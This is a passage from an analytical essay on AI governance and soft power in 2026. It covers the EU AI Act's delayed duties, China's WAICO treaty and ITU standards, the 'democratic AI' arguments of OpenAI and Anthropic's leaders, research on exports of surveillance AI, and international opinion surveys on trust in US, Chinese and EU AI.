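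The EU then postponed the part of the law that they had borrowed. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay weakens the Brussels effect first, because a company has no reason to extend a duty worldwide before it exists in Europe. The effect on attraction is less certain. Nye thought that values attract others when a country lives up to them, and South Korea now has duties in force for its version of high-risk AI while Europe does not, although Seoul has promised at least a year without fines. A parliament considering a similar law can reasonably ask why Europe found its own too hard to apply on time. Part of the answer is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would need. The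 amendment also tightened the Act by adding a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on apps that produce fake nude images.

### Beijing's appeal to development and sovereignty

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed WAICO in July 2025, three days after Trump released his plan. China's plan promises to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (Yan, 2026), an opinion article on a Chinese state portal, makes the fullest case for China's approach. Yan argues that powerful countries have always tried to keep new technologies for themselves, and that in the nuclear age they used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts. Yan adds that they wrote the rules in exclusive forums that ignored farming, basic digital literacy and local infrastructure. China says it will share the technology, leave each state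 free to choose its own path and let poorer countries help write the rules.

The grievance is real, and American policy has strengthened it. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks that Washington's abrupt policy changes, including the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, may make China look like the steadier partner. She wrote this before Beijing proposed its own export controls in October.

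Yan expects sceptics to ask whether this is "merely a soft-power exercise" and answers by pointing to practical help. In Nye's terms this answer weakens Yan's case, because free training is closer to payment than to attraction. The offer is also modest. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, which averages fewer than ten places a year for each of well over a hundred countries. America trains people too. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, describes young people in Burkina Faso learning digital skills on an American-sponsored course, while trainees from Indonesia and Laos study automation in eastern China "along with the Chinese perspective on AI". A course like that could create soft power if the trainees go home persuaded and later advise their ministers.

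The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) has gone through WAICO's public treaty article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, building skills, supporting open-source work and aligning members' rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a company or punish a member. A Council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. With 38 members, 26 would be a quorum and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so China has no formal veto. But it hosts the headquarters, in Shanghai, and has much of the money and technology that the other members hope for. The Council may also accept contributions from companies and individuals.

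Twenty-nine founding states signed the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. They included twelve from Asia, ten from Africa, three from Latin America (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela), and Russia, Serbia and Belarus, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

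Signing the treaty does not make a state a member of the organisation. The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and the Russian government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian news site Vesti. One more state may therefore be enough. If the organisation had only three members, two of them could make decisions in its name.

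Joining is a small commitment, since the treaty sets no entry requirements, scales dues to a country's means and lets members leave on a year's notice. A government might sign because it admires China's approach to AI, hopes for cheap technology or doesn't want to annoy Beijing by refusing, and observers can't tell which from the signature alone.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes the main objection in the CEIAS collection. He argues that "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own part of the internet, in practice means deferring to state control of information, and that WAICO will make this seem normal by training officials and setting standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that Beijing's calls to keep AI under "human control" effectively mean control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

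Sovereignty protects a small country's choice of supplier from a large country's threats, which Malaysia would have valued in 2025, but it also protects a government that censors its citizens from foreign complaint. The purposes that Magliveras lists cover safety, ethics and fair access but not privacy or free expression, which leaves governments plenty of room to use sovereignty to deflect criticism of censorship. There is little evidence yet that WAICO itself will spread Chinese rules. Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, and Blablová thinks that WAICO mostly repackages what China already does with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

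### How a company's proposal becomes a standard

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a technology is made, tested or described, and is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lets companies as well as governments join the groups that write its standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology.

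A proposal of this kind begins as a paper that a company submits to one of the ITU's study groups. If the group takes it up, it appoints an editor, who often comes from the company that proposed it. Members comment on drafts over several meetings, typically for about two years. When the group thinks the text is ready, the ITU circulates it for a four-week last call, and if nobody objects, it becomes an ITU Recommendation. A text that raises policy or regulatory questions is supposed to go through a slower procedure in which the ITU consults governments, so the choice of procedure depends on whether the group considers a facial-recognition system a policy question or a technical one.

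The Financial Times found that Chinese companies had made every surveillance proposal to the ITU in the previous three years, and that the ITU had approved about half of them. It also noted that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. A ministry buying cameras can then copy the ITU standard into its tender, which gives an advantage to suppliers that already build to it.

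Approval still falls well short of control. Bruer and Brake's study of Chinese companies' role in mobile-network standards, *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), cautioned against measuring influence by counting contributions. A count gives a small correction the same weight as a core technology, and some Chinese local governments pay companies for work on international standards, which encourages them to submit more. Large proposals can also fail. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, to the ITU. Western governments and the bodies that maintain the existing protocols objected, and the ITU never adopted it.

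The difference seems to be that other countries turned up to oppose New IP. When only Chinese companies write a standard for surveillance cameras, a ministry that adopts it has no other text to choose. Arranging the options in this way would count as co-optive power under Nye's loose 1990 definition, but under his later one it counts only if the ministry would still pick the Chinese text when it had an alternative. An ITU Recommendation also does not open the European market, because the AI Act relies on standards from Europe's own standards bodies.

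### Who signed what in 2026

About ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A year earlier, the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China signed. The United States still rejected global governance of AI in 2026, as Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said in New Delhi. But the Indian text was voluntary and mostly about spreading access to AI, so both powers could sign it without changing anything at home.

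Governments sign nothing at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. They discuss AI, and the chairs write a summary. Magliveras thinks the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding law. Even so, the United States and China have taken opposite positions on them. China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO treaty, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). In February, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote was a diplomatic defeat for Washington but not much of a victory for Beijing, since many of the 117 had wanted a panel for their own reasons.

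Neither power signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The Call is more specific than the New Delhi text but has far fewer government signatories.

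### Governments that take every offer

Kazakhstan has accepted something from all three powers. Its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai, its national supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, and its 2025 AI law bans social scoring and manipulative systems much as the AI Act does. Kenya joined an American-led network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and later signed the WAICO treaty. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica and buys American chips, and in 2025 one of its universities released K2 Think, a reasoning model it built on Alibaba's Qwen.

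Serbia and Georgia have signed Beijing's treaty even though both are official candidates for EU membership, which would oblige them to adopt EU law, including the AI Act. Caster calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe. That may overstate its importance, because WAICO membership does not yet require anything that would conflict with European law. A conflict would arise only if WAICO agreed common rules that the AI Act forbids, and Serbia would then have to choose between WAICO and the EU.

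Political scientists call this behaviour hedging. A government that accepts every offer has not shown a preference, so each acceptance is poor evidence of attraction. Hedging also gives the government some protection against dependence, as Ethiopia found when it split its telecoms contract between two suppliers, although both were Chinese. Kazakhstan can threaten to buy elsewhere as long as its engineers can work with more than one country's technology.

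## Are people and governments drawn to "democratic AI"?

Governments that hedge reveal little about whose AI they admire. The claim that democratic values make AI more attractive therefore needs other evidence, and its best-known supporters offered little.

In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power. "There is no third option," he added. Three months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. In it he proposed that democracies form an "entente" to gain and keep a lead in powerful AI.

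### Leading is different from attracting

Altman and Amodei each combine two arguments, either of which could be true without the other. The hard power argument is that democracies should have the most capable AI so that autocracies cannot defeat or coerce them. The soft power argument is that countries will prefer what democracies offer.

Amodei's plan is nearly all hard power. The coalition would secure its supply chains, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the "stick", and share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy, which he calls the "carrot". The plan offers very little of what Nye called "honey", or attraction, since a country can join to get new medicines without being drawn to democracy.

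Altman asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres, a clear export policy and new institutions to set norms. He also wrote that America should export its values along with its technology. He cited countries clamouring for the technology as a sign of demand, but that doesn't show that they want the values too. In a passage reprinted by OODA Loop (2024), he predicted that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on AI's scientific, health and educational benefits. Chinese companies have since given away many of their best models, and in June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's.

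OpenAI turned the argument into a sales programme, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, and gave three examples: people can choose how they work with AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. A partner government gets help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and a jointly financed start-up fund. In return it invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies that bans political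 parties.

OpenAI has changed its offer while keeping the slogan. In August 2025 it added its new open-weight models to the programme, and OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* presented this as a way for countries to build "on US-led rails". The change gives partners more independence.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel. He still wanted democracies to lead and supported chip controls. But he wrote more about what democracies might do to their own citizens, and argued that they should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also listed AI companies among those who might abuse AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. That is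 a fair judgment of the strategy, but the newer essay puts more conditions on the democracies that would carry it out.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy altogether. He argues that it harms America's own security, because nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people and winning the race would not put the winner in charge. He objects to the race for capability, so someone who agrees with him could still think other countries would prefer AI that respects rights.

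### What buyers of surveillance AI want

If authoritarian AI has its own appeal, it would probably show in the demand for surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies sold facial recognition and related AI abroad. They started with the sources of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals and had research assistants check the results. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

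China is a large exporter in general, so the economists also compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they looked at whether one sold surveillance AI to the other and whether it sold the comparison technologies. China's tendency to export surveillance AI in particular exceeded other countries' by 47 percentage points.

Beraja and colleagues grouped autocracies with weak democracies, using a standard score of how democratic a country is. Among the 100 largest economies, the average country in this group made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones. After adjusting for the buyer's wealth and distance, and comparing with other advanced technologies, they estimate that being an autocracy or weak democracy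 raised the chance of buying surveillance AI from China by about 22 percentage points. The effect for American exports was indistinguishable from zero. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. Neither did the bans on such sales that three American companies announced from 2018 onwards, because the pattern also appears in earlier deals.

The timing of the deals is the best clue to what the buyers wanted. When an autocracy or weak democracy had an unusually turbulent year (one standard deviation more unrest), its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but the researchers found no such rise for American surveillance AI, for other Chinese technology or among mature democracies. They did find a similar pattern for Chinese weapons. A government that buys surveillance AI and weapons during unrest probably wants to control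 the crowds, and it could want that without having any opinion of one-party rule.

A government that buys Chinese surveillance technology may admire how Chinese police work. Chinese companies developed much of this technology for police forces that wanted to suppress unrest, and a foreign interior minister might want it for that record. Nye would call this attraction, but only to a method of policing and only among officials, since the people being filmed have no say. Price could also explain the purchase. Beraja and colleagues know the contract value for only about 5% of deals and cannot test whether Beijing subsidises them. There would be better evidence of attraction to a political model if a buyer copied Chinese law as well as buying the cameras, or chose the Chinese system over an equally cheap and effective rival.

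Autocracies and weak democracies also have many other suppliers. They averaged 8.5 surveillance deals each, with Chinese companies making only about a quarter of these sales, American companies about a tenth, and companies from elsewhere the rest. Germany was second only to China in "smart city" systems, which combine cameras and other sensors across a town. In September 2025 Amnesty International reported that Pakistan had built its national internet firewall first with technology from the Canadian company Sandvine and later with a system from China's Geedge Networks that used American and French components. Pakistan appears to have chosen its suppliers for the parts they could provide. The same month, the Associated Press reported that American companies, including IBM, had helped to design and build China's own surveillance systems.

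It is harder to establish whether the purchases made governments more repressive. Elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to increase its control may explain both the purchases and the less fair elections. They found a similar but less certain decline where such governments had bought American technology. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. With so few countries, the difference may be due to chance.

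All of these companies were selling openly to willing governments. Some Chinese surveillance abroad is covert and has no foreign customer, so it counts as sharp power. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

### What people abroad say

Two recent surveys were directly about AI. For *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed about 28,000 people outside the United States in early 2025. In 2026 the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which countries' AI models they trusted. The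 Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives each country's score, which is the share of people who trust its models minus the share who distrust them.

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a third survey, which measured only general reputation. Pew surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026.

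| Question | About AI? | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust to regulate AI effectively (2025, median of 25 countries) | Yes | 37% | 27% | 53% |
| Net trust in AI models (2026, 15 countries) | Yes | +16 | −8 | – |
| Favourable view of the country (2026, median of 20 countries) | No | 36% | 46% | – |
| Government respects its people's personal freedoms (2026, median of 36 countries) | No | 39% | 26% | – |

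The EU's lead is the best survey evidence that people are drawn to democratic AI, since Europe's reputation in AI rests on its rules rather than its models. But someone may think that a government which censors chatbots regulates them "effectively". Majorities in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia trusted the EU, but only about a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

People's trust in a country on AI may largely reflect what they already think of that country. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. Japan had the highest net trust in the Public First poll, at +22, although its companies make none of the leading models, so people seem to have been rating the country more than its AI.

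In 2026, Pew repeated its questions about AI regulation with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that China was trusted more than the US in a striking number of places, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of these five was in the 2025 survey, so their answers don't show a change in opinion, but they suggest that the 2025 medians, which drew heavily on Europe, made China look less trusted than it is across Asia.

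Admiration for a country's AI industry does not guarantee trust in it, either. In 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, including Canada, Britain and France, respondents tended to rank China ahead of the United States in AI capability, but people trusted models from their own country most. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that most people who distrusted American models used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Opinions about who is ahead may not be very firm. Americans in the Public First poll put their own country ahead by 51% to 24%, but Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that Americans were three times as likely to name China as the United States, and many were unsure.

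General opinion has moved sharply towards China. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. By 2026, people preferred the United States in only six of the 36 countries surveyed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability* attributes the change partly to American tariffs, aid cuts and contempt for allies. These explain why people like the United States less, but they don't give people a reason to want AI built the Chinese way.

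The answers about personal freedom are the most relevant to the democratic AI argument. People are still more likely to say that the American government respects its citizens' freedoms than that the Chinese government does, yet more of them now like China than the United States, so respect for freedom evidently doesn't settle which country they prefer. America's lead on freedom is also shrinking. In Sweden, the share who said that the American government respects personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026, and in South Korea it fell from 76% to 51%. Mexicans are now more likely to say this about China's government (35%) than about America's (20%).

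An experiment gives better evidence that China's system can attract people. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, Daniel Mattingly and colleagues randomly assigned some 6,000 people in 19 countries to watch real videos from the Chinese government, the American government, both or neither. The Chinese videos made viewers more likely to believe that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. They moved the average viewer from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, and American videos were less persuasive when people saw both. Random assignment let the researchers attribute the change to the videos, which they could not have done with an opinion poll. But they measured opinions soon after the viewing, before people had heard many counterarguments, and the videos concerned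 political and economic systems, not AI. The experiment suggests that China could win support for its approach to AI by promising competent government, though nobody has yet tested this.

### Do democracies live up to the label?

Some critics think that "democratic AI" is mainly a way to sell American products. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an undertone in Altman's article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. OpenAI's security paper for its partners lists maintaining "our technology leadership" and promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and OpenAI is open about wanting investment. The more serious problem is that OpenAI's May 2025 announcement asked partner governments for money but set no conditions about elections, courts or a free press. It also included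 no way for outsiders to check whether a partner was using AI to amass control.

Others object that democracies also behave badly. The left-wing American magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying a military that had just invaded a sovereign country. Europe's record is mixed too. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to search combined personal records for likely welfare fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

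The usual reply is that democracies are imperfect but can correct themselves, and the record on domestic abuses mostly supports this. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, and the Dutch government stopped using it. After newspapers revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, an appeals court found the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. In 2023 Polish voters removed a government that had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against opposition politicians, and the new parliament opened an inquiry. Chinese courts sometimes protect people from companies. In 2020, for example, one ordered a Hangzhou wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data. But they offer no comparable remedy against surveillance by the Party.

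However, these corrections mostly help a country's own citizens. Soft power depends on foreigners, who will judge whether a country lives up to its values largely by how it treats them. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but in 2024 it renewed the law that allows the agency to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. A hospital in Nairobi that lost Claude Fable 5 in the June 2026 cut-off would have had no American representative to complain to. Courts occasionally help people abroad. In 2024 an American judge held NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, liable for hacking about 1,400 WhatsApp users, many of them outside the United States, but it took a rich American company, WhatsApp, to bring the case.

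Altman's two camps also leave out much of the world. Brazil, a democracy, signed the WAICO treaty, and the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, joined an American coalition. In Pew's 2025 survey, people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia were more likely to trust than distrust both the United States and China on AI regulation. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. A Brazilian ministry can already run Chinese weights on American chips under Brazilian privacy law, without having to call the result democratic or authoritarian. Altman could reply that other countries must eventually depend on the United States or China because only those two make the most capable models, which may be true of the next frontier model.
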